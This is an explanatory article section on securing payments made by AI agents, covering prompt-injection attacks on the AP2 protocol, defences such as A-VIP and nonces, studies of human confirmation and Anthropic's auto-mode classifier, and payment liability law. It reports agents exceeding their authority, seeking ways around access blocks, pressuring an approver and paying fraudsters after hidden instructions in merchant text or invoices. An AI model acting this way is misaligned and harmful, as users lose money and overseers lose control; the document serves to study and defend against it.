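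Louck and colleagues argue that AP2 can't rely on the choice of model, because resistance to attack doesn't depend on vendor or price. The Vault Whisper attack succeeded 5% of the time against Google's openly available Gemma 4 and 95% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Their comparison of two models with the same price is weaker evidence, because both were highly vulnerable, with success rates of 95% and 85%. A developer can still test several models and pick a resistant one, but AP2's owner can't, because other companies decide which models to run.

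### What A-VIP blocks and what it leaves to the user

Louck and colleagues also built a defence for AP2 called A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection). Its main checks compare the agent's actions with records of what the user authorised and what the merchant displayed, rather than trying to judge whether the merchant's text is malicious.

To prevent Vault Whisper, A-VIP stops the agent from choosing whose payment methods to request. The agent sends only the ID of the current login session, and the credential provider looks up the user. The safer reset tool for account recovery similarly gives the model no way to enter a different email address. The agent then receives a token that works once, for one cart and one merchant. The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary access check by the provider would also prevent the leak, but their token also can't be reused elsewhere.

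For Branded Whisper, A-VIP keeps a copy of each product and price that the merchant displayed. It rejects a cart if:

- an item or price differs from what the merchant displayed
- the quantity exceeds what the user requested
- the total doesn't equal the sum of its lines
- the money would go to someone other than the merchant that displayed the product

These rules, together with checks for reused mandates, caught all seven kinds of altered cart in the study. Louck and colleagues report that no legitimate carts were blocked, but this result rests more on the logic of the rules than on tests with real shops. If a shop raises a price between display and checkout, for example, A-VIP would presumably reject the cart until the agent fetched the listing again.

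Selection Whisper passes all of these checks. The researchers ran 68 carts from successful attacks through A-VIP, which accepted them all. This was correct under A-VIP's own rules, because each cart contained a real product at its displayed price.

A-VIP can only refer such a purchase to the user. It finds the cheapest product that meets the request and asks for confirmation if the cart contains a more expensive one. This check flagged all 68 carts, but it also interrupted legitimate purchases. In 24 requests where the more expensive product was the right choice, A-VIP asked for confirmation in all 16 that had no budget and in none of the eight that had one.

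Louck and colleagues write that stating a budget removes the extra questions without reducing coverage. That seems too optimistic, because the rule treats a budget as permission to spend up to it. A user who sets a limit of $150 would get no warning if a false claim moved the agent from the $90 shoes to the $140 pair. The rule also misses a promoted product that costs no more than the alternative. Somebody also has to decide which products "meet the request", which is easy for a named shoe in a known size but hard for "something comfortable for long walks".

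A-VIP adds roughly 20 milliseconds to a typical purchase and makes no calls to a language model. Its weakest part is a supplementary scanner that looks for suspicious wording. The scanner wrongly blocked 12% of a deliberately varied set of harmless texts, and rewritten versions of the Branded Whisper instructions got past it 79% of the time. Credential providers and merchants' payment processors would both have to change their software to adopt the new tokens.

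### Using one mandate twice

Someone can also misuse a mandate that records the user's wishes perfectly. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. The first is a replay, in which an agent submits the same mandate again after a timeout, or a thief submits a copy taken from a log. In the second, someone redirects a mandate meant for one merchant to another. The signature stays valid in both cases because the mandate's text hasn't changed.

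The eBay researchers propose adding a nonce, a number that works only once. The verifier records the nonce when it first accepts the mandate and rejects any later request that contains it. To prevent redirection, the mandate also includes a hash of the task, the agent, the merchant and the permitted action. Both are necessary because a nonce doesn't stop a thief from using a mandate for the first time at the wrong merchant.

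In a simulation, a verifier with both measures stopped every attack, while one that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none. This was almost guaranteed, since the simpler verifier could not recognise a replay. The more useful finding is that the verifier with both measures took about 3.8 milliseconds per check at 10,000 payments a second.

A nonce can also block a legitimate retry after a failed connection, which leaves the agent unable to determine whether it has paid. A-VIP avoids this with a form of idempotency key. The credential provider stores the first result and returns it when the agent retries.

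Version 0.2 of AP2 ties each closed mandate to one checkout, which makes redirection harder. For open mandates, it forbids the agent from presenting another until it has received a rejection for the previous one. But this rule only works if the agent obeys it, and AP2's designers say that everyone should treat agents as potential attackers. To be safe, a credential provider has to keep its own record of which mandates agents have used.

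### An analysis of version 0.2

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (August 2026) analysed version 0.2 more broadly in *Beyond the Mandate*, listing 48 threats and rating eight as high-risk. They could not find a complete public deployment of AP2, so they demonstrated the attacks on a system they had built themselves.

The ratings measure severity before any safeguards, so they don't show how likely an attack is. They seem fairly consistent. Eight other experts rated a selection of the threats, and their ratings led to the same severity band 92.5% of the time.

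In one demonstration, a user wants a camera for no more than $50 and plans to be away during the purchase. The merchant claims in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom" at checkout, so the agent drafts an open mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on who receives the money. A second agent is supposed to check the draft against the user's request, but a recent change to its prompt has made it too lenient. The user sees the higher limit and the merchant's explanation, and signs. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera, and all the signatures are valid.

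This attack works only if several things go wrong, including the user accepting the explanation. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum, point out any missing restriction on payees, and refuse any limit higher than the one the user set. The last check would be most reliable if the user typed their limit directly into the trusted surface, because otherwise that limit would come from the agent, which the merchant has misled.

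In another demonstration, an attacker directs the agent to an endpoint whose AP2 identifier differs from the real one by one character. The endpoint supports only version 0.1, so the purchase goes ahead without the newer protections against replay. An agent that requires the identifier to match exactly is safe from this attack.

In Google's sample code, the shopping agent fills in information that payment companies use to decide whether to ask a cardholder for extra proof. A fraudster with a stolen card can run their own agent and have it report that the cardholder has already passed this check. The agent is doing what its user wants, so a more honest or careful model wouldn't protect the cardholder. Aviv and colleagues propose that payment companies accept this information only if an authorised source has signed it.

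### Whether AP2 limits the damage

AP2's designers don't claim to stop these manipulations. In their security document, as quoted by Louck and colleagues, they call preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and argue that enforcing the constraints in mandates keeps the worst-case impacts "strictly bounded". This is a sensible aim, and the caterer's $200 cap works on the same principle, but the approach works only if somebody sets the constraints.

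AP2 comes with two sample shopping agents. The one for absent users specifies permitted payees and a range of amounts. The one for users who are present, which Louck and colleagues attacked, sets no constraints, and AP2's software finds no violation when the list of constraints is empty. A developer who builds on that sample therefore gets no constraints to limit the damage from an attack.

The rationale for the omission is that a user who is present approves the exact purchase. A user who reads the screen should notice a wrong price or an extra item. They are much less likely to notice Selection Whisper, because the screen shows a genuine product at its displayed price and they may not know that the cheaper one is still for sale.

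The researchers also tested what the absent-user agent's constraints would have done, using successful attacks on 27 models.

| Result of the attack | Cases | Effect of the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Money goes to the attacker | 634 | The payee list blocks all of them |
| The price rises at checkout | 534 | A limit at the requested price blocks all of them |
| An unrequested item appears at the same total | 597 | The amount limit allows all of them |
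| The agent picks a more expensive product | 567 | A tight limit blocks all of them, but a generous one doesn't |

The designers' claim therefore holds up fairly well for theft and overcharging when there are tight constraints. Users have more trouble setting a tight price limit when shopping for something new, because they often don't know the right price until the agent has looked.

A mandate's constraints can't prevent the Vault Whisper attack, because the agent looks up payment methods before there is a cart to check against the mandate. The credential provider has to refuse the lookup.

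## Asking a person to confirm

Several of these safeguards ask the user to confirm as a last step. A-VIP does so for some purchases, and Meta's Rule of Two calls for it with most agents that make payments. Confirmation prevents a bad payment only if the agent stops to ask for it and the person notices what is wrong. Since January 2025, OpenAI has published figures on how often its agents stop, and the rates are fairly good. The best data on how often people notice a problem come from Anthropic in 2026, and they show a poor rate.

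### Ways to ask

An agent can ask the user to confirm every action that affects the outside world. OpenAI gave Operator a policy of this kind, which covered actions such as making purchases, sending emails and deleting calendar events. The user sees each decision, but a long task can produce many requests.

Asking a person to confirm only payments above a threshold, such as $50, reduces the number of requests. An attacker can stay below the threshold, as with the $3 fake software licence, or split a large payment into small ones, so the software should also check the running total. European banks already follow a similar rule. They may skip the usual identity check for online payments of up to €30, but only until the unchecked payments total more than €100 or, if the bank counts payments instead, until there have been five in a row.

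A user can instead approve a plan before the agent starts, which requires one careful decision, while step-by-step approval might require thirty. But when the user approves a plan to buy a camera, the agent hasn't yet found the seller or the price, so someone still has to check the final payment.

For logins and checkout pages, the agent can hand the browser to the user, who types the password or card number and then hands control back. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* describes this kind of handover in OpenAI's product. It can keep the password from the agent, but after a login the agent can do everything the session allows, including paying with any saved card. Handing over the payment page protects more, because the user submits the payment. OpenAI has also used a "watch mode", which pauses the agent on sensitive sites, such as email, when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page.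 Watch mode can detect whether someone is at the computer, but it can't tell whether they are reading.

Companies often require a second person to approve large transfers, and they can do the same for transfers made by an agent. The second approver helps when the first is careless or dishonest. The lenient decisions of Seymour Cash, the AI manager at Anthropic's shop, suggest that a second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for a second person. An agent may also pressure the approver, as one did in AISI's hacking exercise.

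The last design is a delay with a right to cancel. The agent schedules a payment for the next day, notifies the user, and lets it go ahead unless they object. This suits a routine bill but not a concert ticket that may sell out within the hour. It also treats silence as consent, so it doesn't protect users who ignore the notice. Ordinary confirmation should instead hold the payment until the user answers. According to the AI Agent Index, ChatGPT's agent can in some cases continue when a user doesn't respond to a request for feedback, although it needs the user's input to check out a shopping cart.

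### How often agents stop to ask

If an agent pays by calling a "pay" tool, ordinary code can require the user to approve every payment with a click. An agent in a browser pays by pressing a button on a shop's page, and the software around the model may not be able to identify that button. Confirmation then depends on the model recognising that it is about to buy something. OpenAI measures this as recall, the share of cases needing confirmation in which the model requests it.

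| Agent or model | Date | General recall | Recall for financial transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, first version | January 2025 | 92% | – |
| Operator with the o3 model | May 2025 | 94% | 100% |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 93% | 98% |

The first figure, from OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), is an average over 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. OpenAI repeated the test when it gave Operator a newer model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) calls 91.0% an underestimate because the test wrongly counted many correct runs as failures. The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The test cases may have changed by then, so a difference of a point or two means little.

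Operator bought Fowler's eggs at about the time of the first result, so an agent with a 92% rate can still make real mistakes. At 98%, an agent that makes 50 purchases a year has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of making at least one without asking, if the test cases are typical. The user would probably have approved most of the purchases it made without asking, so the expected loss is much smaller than the percentage suggests.

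The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes OpenAI's newest test, a harder one set in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, near-identical items and complicated permissions. Each task still has a safe way to finish. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0%, and it fell to 7.4% when OpenAI added a confirmation policy, which is written instructions about when to stop and ask. With the same change, GPT-6 Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%.

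The same model can therefore ask before 98% of financial transactions in one test and still make unauthorised ones 7.4% of the time in another. The first test measures whether a model identifies a payment as needing confirmation. The second also includes cases where the model may treat permission as already given. OpenAI gives its users' agents the policy by default, so 7.4% and 4.3% are the more relevant figures. However, OpenAI designed the test cases to provoke errors, so these figures don't show how often ordinary tasks go wrong.

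Recall can also reward asking too often, because a model that asked before every click would score 100%. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.4 Thinking for "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", which it lists among deceptive behaviours. "Deceptive" seems a strong word for this, but the test is useful because needless questions make people less likely to read the next one.

### How well people decide when asked

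Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users before running most commands. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The earlier article describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly have to click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve.

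A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. To measure attention, someone has to insert a dangerous command and count how many reviewers catch it.

Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands in permission prompts, using 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Auto mode, the automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

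Fatigue accounts for only part of the failure. Even early in a session, the testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands, and this fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some may not have understood the commands, and some may not have cared because they had no stake in the code. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because customers get more from an agent that can work alone. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode than under the previous default.

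People may catch more than 13.6% of bad payments, because a payee and an amount are much easier to read than a shell command and people tend to care about their own money. But nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on payments, so developers who rely on confirmation are guessing at its most important number, the share of bad payments that people catch.

OpenAI's early estimate for Operator shows how much depends on that number. Before adding safeguards, the company gave the model 100 prompts typical of what it expected from users, and the model made 13 errors. Five were irreversible or possibly severe, including the wrong item in a food order. OpenAI wrote that confirmations reduced the risk by about 90%. If Operator asked 92% of the time, a 90% reduction would require users to catch about 98% of the errors it showed them. If they caught only 13.6%, the reduction would be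 about 12.5%. (OpenAI may have weighted errors by severity, which would change the sums somewhat.)

Browser makers encountered the same problem years earlier. In *Alice in Warningland*, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked past about 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's encryption certificate but only 33% of Firefox's. In both browsers, they clicked past fewer than a quarter of malware and phishing warnings. People evidently heed some warnings, and the design makes a large difference. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains as they viewed repeated warnings. Activity in the areas that process images fell sharply the second time people saw a warning, but it fell less when the warning changed its appearance.

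Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts for single commands. This suggests that they read the plans. But the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch danger, because a developer might reject a safe plan if they would rather solve the problem another way.

People who find the prompts tiresome may also turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had skipped permission checks altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A shopper who could tick "always allow purchases" might do so after the tenth request for groceries, and the agent could then buy the camera from a fake shop without asking.

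### Letting a classifier choose what people see

The usual reply to approval fatigue is to have software handle the routine cases and involve a person only in the doubtful ones. Auto mode is the best-documented example. It lets harmless operations such as reading a file go ahead at once and sends riskier ones to a classifier, a model whose only job is to allow or block an action. The classifier works in two stages:

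1. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and errs on the side of blocking.
2. If the filter blocks the action, the model looks again and reasons about it before deciding.

The fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. The second look reduced this to 0.4%, but it also let through more of the actions that it should have stopped. Together, the two stages missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

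Filtering at these error rates could make human review much more worthwhile. Suppose ten in every 10,000 actions are dangerous. Without a filter, a person would have to review 10,000 prompts to find those ten. The classifier would flag about eight of the dangerous actions and about 40 harmless ones. A person who reviewed only those 48 would find a real problem in roughly one prompt out of six, often enough to give them a good reason to read each one.

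However, auto mode doesn't normally pass flagged actions to the user. Instead, the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer approach. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This reduces interruptions in coding, where there is often another way to do the job. But an agent that can't pay on one site might try a different one, much as Operator moved to Instacart, so a blocked payment should probably go straight to a person.

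Agents also differ in how they respond to a refusal. In an OpenAI test with mostly low-stakes barriers, such as an access-denied error, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the restriction in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. OpenAI ran the test without the outside controls that might have stopped the models.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the results because they may contain injected instructions. This makes sense for commands, since sending passwords to a stranger's website is suspicious whatever prompted it. It works less well for bills. If a user writes "pay my electricity bill", the classifier receives that request and a payment to an account number. The number came from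 a file that the classifier can't read, so it can't tell a genuine bill from an altered one. It would have to block both or allow both, unless it could check the number against a list of known payees.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" some work hasn't agreed to overwrite its history, and approving one action doesn't approve the next similar one. The same mistake could easily happen with purchases, if "Find me a cheap hotel in Lyon" were treated as permission to book one.

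*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test that deliberately focused on such ambiguous cases, found a miss rate of 81% across 128 scenarios, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Because of that focus, the figure isn't comparable with the 17% Anthropic reported. The rate was high partly because many risky changes were edits to files in the user's project, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. A payment filter would have a similar gap if it checked the "pay" tool but not a browser with a saved card.

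Anthropic has since reported better results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode contained a serious harm the user hadn't asked for. People choose which mode to use, so part of that difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

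In another test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models with auto mode on, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence that auto mode helps, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even without permission checks, which left the classifier almost nothing to stop. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode, which suggests that a classifier can help a more vulnerable model considerably. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since then.

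OpenAI has begun to test Auto-review on spending by dots, the always-on agents it launched in September 2026. It wrote 30 synthetic cases in which an agent spends money or enters an agreement without enough approval, and 30 for each of five other kinds of problem. OpenAI says Auto-review generally did well, but somewhat worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action, which is also when a person would most want to be asked.

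Anthropic says that auto mode does not replace careful human review when the stakes are high, and it recommends that people check high-stakes production changes themselves.

### What a confirmation should show

A person can catch an error only if the confirmation screen shows it. If Operator had asked Fowler to approve the eggs at the total it later reported, he could have read the request carefully and still agreed to the wrong amount. The details on the screen must therefore come from the transaction itself, because an agent that has made a mistake or is following an attacker's instructions may describe the payment wrongly.

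European payment law already requires something close to this. Under the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which supplements the EU's second Payment Services Directive, banks have to link each approval of an online payment to its amount and payee, a requirement known as dynamic linking. For an electricity bill, it works like this:

1. The bank receives an order to pay €84.20 to a particular payee.
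2. It shows the customer that amount and that payee, typically in the bank's own app.
3. When the customer approves, the bank's system generates a code that is valid only for that amount and payee.
4. The bank checks the code against the order. If anyone has changed the amount or the payee, the code is invalid and the payment fails.

The bank must also protect these details from tampering, including while they are on screen. Even if an agent told the user that a payment was for an electricity bill, the app would show who would actually receive the money. AP2's trusted surface applies the same principle to the goods as well.

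Dynamic linking was meant for people who make their own payments, and it leaves some gaps when an agent pays for them. If the agent can read the code or operate the app, it could approve its own payments. The rule also covers only the amount and the payee, so a customer who approves €84.20 to a well-known shop won't learn from the code that the agent has ordered the wrong shoes.

A confirmation for an agent's purchase should show the item and the consequence of approving, such as a payment that repeats every month or a bank transfer that normally can't be reversed. It should also show when the user has never paid the account before. This could expose an altered bill, since a customer who has paid the same electricity company for years would have reason to wonder why its account is new.

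Each approval should cover one action and then expire, so that the agent doesn't have to remember which task it belonged to. OpenAI tested dots on a series of tasks in which the limits of their authority often changed without the user saying so. When the company increased the number of tasks between the first and the last from five to ten, the share of runs with a moderate overstep rose from 8.6% to 19.7%, though none of the oversteps was severe. In a separate test, dots behaved correctly in all 17 cases in which someone explicitly changed a permission during a task.

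### Confirming a job posting or a new recovery address

The same approach works for hiring and account recovery, with different details on the screen.

| Action | What the person should see | What should cancel the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The payee and account, the total with fees, the item, and whether anyone can reverse it | A different payee, amount or item |
| Job posting | The full text, the number of places, the total cost, and any address or name it reveals | Any change to the text, places or pay |
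| New recovery address | The old and new addresses, and a warning that whoever reads the new one can take over the account | A different address or account |

Suppose an agent tells a shop owner that it wants to hire someone to "check a delivery route", but its job posting asks 20 workers to photograph the back entrance of a warehouse for $10 each. The agent's summary sounds harmless, and a payment prompt for $10 would look trivial. Showing the owner the full posting and the $200 total would give them a reasonable chance of spotting the problem. The agent could also change the job in later messages to the workers, so the software would have to ask the owner to confirm again before the agent sent new instructions.

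If the owner is the one who wants the photographs, the approval has to come from the hiring site instead.

A request to confirm a new recovery address has to go to a phone or mailbox that was on the account before the conversation began. If Meta's support tool had asked the hackers "Are you sure you want to add this address?", they would have answered yes. An owner who has lost access to both the old phone and the old mailbox can't confirm, so the site then needs the stronger proof or the waiting period that other recovery systems use.

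### When asking is worth the interruption

Whether to ask about a payment depends on how much loss the question is likely to prevent and what the interruption costs. The expected saving is

chance of error × loss × chance that the person notices

For a $400 payment with a 0.5% chance of error and a 60% chance that the person notices, this gives

0.5% × $400 × 60% = $1.20

If the user's time is worth $30 an hour and the question takes 30 seconds, asking costs 25 cents, so the agent should ask. The weakest assumption is the chance that the user notices a problem, and the result depends heavily on it. The table shows results for a 60% chance and for two rates from Anthropic's coding experiment.

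| Chance that the person notices | Expected saving on $400 | Ask about payments above |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $1.20 | $83 |
| 13.6% | $0.27 | $368 |
| 5% | $0.10 | $1,000 |

If a user has a 5% chance of noticing a problem, the time they spend confirming a $400 payment is worth more than the money saved by asking. A clearer screen that raises this chance would do more good than asking less often.

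Asking more questions can also make the user less attentive to each one. Suppose an agent makes six payments of $400 and 54 of $20 in a month. If it asks only about the six large ones and the user notices 60% of errors, the expected saving is $7.20 and the interruptions cost $1.50. If it asks about all 60 and the user notices only 13.6% of errors, the testers' average, the expected saving falls to about $2.37 and the cost rises to $15.

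The chance of error is hard to estimate too. An honest mistake may be equally likely at any price, but an attacker who knows the threshold will choose an amount just below it. The assumed error rate should be higher for a shop the user has never paid and for a payment whose details come from a web page. If that rate is 5% instead of 0.5%, and the user has a 60% chance of noticing an error, the agent should ask about any payment above $8.33.

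The loss should exclude whatever the user can expect to get back, so there is less reason to ask about a refundable card payment than about a cryptocurrency transfer of the same amount. Asking can also cost much more than 25 cents. If the user is asleep, the agent may miss a cheap fare while it waits for an answer.

Asking a person to confirm a purchase is almost useless when the confirmation screen doesn't reveal the error. For example, a merchant may have falsely told the agent that a cheaper pair of shoes was no longer available. The question would be useful if the screen showed the cheaper pair beside the more expensive one and marked the merchant's claim as unverified.

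It is easier to decide whether to ask for confirmation before changing a recovery address. If losing the account would cost the owner $5,000, asking still saves an expected $1.25, five times what it costs, even with only a 0.5% chance that the change is an error and a 5% chance that the person asked would notice. People change these addresses so rarely that the extra question would hardly add to their fatigue.

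## Who bears the loss

When neither a limit nor a confirmation stops a bad payment, the loss falls on the user, the bank, the seller or the company that provides the agent. Under payment law, which of them bears it depends mostly on whether the user authorised the payment. Most of the rules are older than AI agents, so lawyers apply them by analogy with a relative or employee who borrows a card.

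Suppose a user tells an agent to buy headphones for up to $100 from a named shop, and the agent pays $400 to a different seller. In the United States, who bears the loss depends on whether the money came from a consumer's bank account, a credit card or a business account.

### Bank accounts and debit cards

Regulation E covers electronic transfers from American consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit.

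The agent had no authority to spend $400, but the payment may still not count as an unauthorized transfer. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or login, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's authority has ended. The official comment gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority they were given, and makes the consumer "fully liable". On that reading, the user loses the whole $400, not just the $300 above the limit.

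Arguing that software isn't a "person", which the regulation defines as a human being or an organisation, probably doesn't help the user. If the agent isn't a person, no person other than the consumer initiated the payment, so the payment still doesn't count as unauthorised. If the relevant person is the company that runs the agent, the user gave that company access. An article on the legal site Mondaq calls this question largely settled in the banks' favour, although *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that courts have yet to apply agency law to autonomous AI.

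If a fraudster persuades an agent to pay him directly, the user may lose everything in the account. If he instead gets the card number out of the agent and makes the payment himself, the user may lose only $50, because transfers by someone who obtained the card through fraud count as unauthorised. Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, a user who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss is liable for at most $50. A later report can raise this to $500, and there is no fixed cap on transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the fraud, if an earlier report would have prevented them.

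Under Regulation E, banks rarely pay for an agent's mistakes, so they have little financial reason to build limits for agents. Users have a strong reason to set limits themselves. Kiplinger reports a security executive's advice to give the agent a separate account with a small balance. With $150 in the account and no overdraft, the $400 payment would fail. Users who shut down an agent also need to tell the bank, because the shutdown alone doesn't end their liability for payments the agent has the credentials to make.

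### Credit cards

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, no matter how late the cardholder reports it. *Back to Basics*, from America's Credit Unions, contrasts this with the rising tiers of liability under Regulation E. However, Regulation Z defines unauthorised use more narrowly. Under *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (GovInfo, 2014), use is unauthorised only if the person using the card lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority".

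An agent has apparent authority when the cardholder's own conduct gives an outsider good reason to think the agent is allowed to act for the cardholder. Whether an agent has it usually depends on state agency law, as a federal appeals court explained in a decision published by FindLaw. In the headphones case, the seller received valid card details and couldn't see the $100 limit. The agent probably had apparent authority, so the $50 cap wouldn't apply.

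A limit that the seller can see might change who bears the loss. If the payment came with a mandate naming another shop and a $100 maximum, the seller would find it hard to argue that the agent seemed entitled to spend $400. A signed limit would then have legal value even if no software enforced it, though no court has yet tested this argument.

Cardholders can also use Regulation Z to dispute a charge for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. If the user refuses the headphones, the issuer may have to credit the $400, which in practice it recovers from the seller, even if the seller did nothing except fill the order. As Mondaq points out, a user who merely dislikes the agent's choice has an incentive to describe the problem as non-acceptance.

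Sellers therefore have the most reason to demand proof that an agent is authorized to act. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects sellers who can't get acceptable proof to block agents with their existing fraud controls. Large sellers can also use contracts to make the agent's provider cover the loss, but small sellers rarely have the bargaining power to do this.

Business cards get only part of this protection. Regulation Z generally covers only consumer credit, but CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* extends the rules on unauthorised use to business cards. The caterer with a $200 cap could invoke the $50 limit if a thief used her card, but she might not have a consumer's right to dispute a disappointing purchase.

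### Business transfers and wires

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs commercial payment orders and wire transfers, and every US state has adopted it in much the same form. Under Arizona's statute, *47-4A202. Authorized and verified payment orders*, a payment binds customers if they authorised it or are responsible for it under agency law.

If a bank and its customer have agreed on a security procedure, a payment that passes it binds the customer "whether or not authorized", as long as the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith. So if a company gives an agent its bank login and the agent passes such a procedure, the company loses the money even if the agent had no authority to send it.

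An exception in New York State Senate's *Section 4-A-203. Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders* bars the bank from keeping an unauthorised payment if the customer proves that no one in two groups caused it, even indirectly. The first group is anyone the customer entrusted with making payments. The second is anyone who got into the customer's payment systems or obtained its security information from a source the customer controlled. Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-203* adds that the customer must rule out the second group even if the customer was not at fault.

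A company that installed the agent itself would struggle to prove that the payment was not caused, even indirectly, by its own staff or by someone who had gained access to its payment system. If its bookkeeper set up the agent, the bookkeeper arguably caused the payment indirectly. If an attacker hid an instruction to the agent in an invoice, the bank could argue that the attacker had reached the payment system through the agent.

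Under Article 4A, a company is better protected if it gives its payment limits to the bank as well as to the agent. The bank can rely on the security procedure only if it also complies with the customer's written restrictions on which payments to accept. A bank that agreed to reject payments above $100 and then sent $400 would therefore be in a much weaker position.

Companies can also give up protection. Suppose a bank offers to phone an employee before each transfer, and the company refuses because it wants its agent to work overnight. If the company then chooses a weaker procedure and agrees in writing to be bound by it, that procedure counts as reasonable under the code. Public.Law's *ORS 74A.2020* contains Oregon's version of the written-agreement requirement.

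| Source of the $400 | Main test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer bank account or debit card | Did the user give the agent access? | The user loses $400 unless the seller refunds it |
| Consumer credit card | Did the agent seem to have authority, and did the user accept the goods? | The user owes $400 at first, but may recover it from the seller through a dispute |
| Business transfer or wire | Did the payment pass an agreed security procedure? | The company loses $400 unless the bank ignored its written limits or an exception applies |

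### Frauds that deceive the agent

In the headphones case, the seller could be honest. Britain protects payers more strongly when the recipient is a fraudster, but its rules are written for cases where the fraudster deceived a human.

Arzu Abbasova gives a hypothetical example in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary for RUSI, the British defence and security think tank. A very small business lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that changes the bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster without the owner ever seeing the invoice.

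UK law gives the owner two possible routes to a refund:

1. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, banks must refund unauthorised payments. The bank can reply that the owner consented in advance by letting the agent pay invoices. The owner can answer that this consent covered real suppliers, not whoever managed to alter an invoice.
2. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse many victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. The scheme covers consumers, charities and very small businesses. But it defines the fraud as one that manipulates, deceives or persuades "a consumer", and nobody has clarified whether deceiving the consumer's software counts.

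The payment could therefore fall outside the first route because it was sufficiently authorised, and outside the second because it involved too little deception of a person. A court could treat deceiving the agent as deceiving its owner, which would fit the scheme's purpose, but a bank could reasonably argue that the wording does not allow this.

Reimbursement may depend on whether the person or their agent makes the payment. In June 2026 the scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT's shopping answers included fake websites posing as the shoe brand Russell & Bromley. Someone who followed such a link and paid by bank transfer would have been a human victim of deception, which is the ordinary case for reimbursement. If their agent had chosen the same site and paid, they would face Abbasova's problem.

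According to Mondaq's *APP Fraud*, the scheme excludes even clear APP claims if the payment was above £85,000 or made outside two domestic payment systems. Victims have little other recourse in court, because the UK Supreme Court ruled in *Philipp v Barclays* (2023) that a bank's duty to question suspicious orders doesn't apply to payments the customer personally authorised. The scheme also wouldn't cover buying the headphones by mistake from an honest seller, because it only covers fraud.

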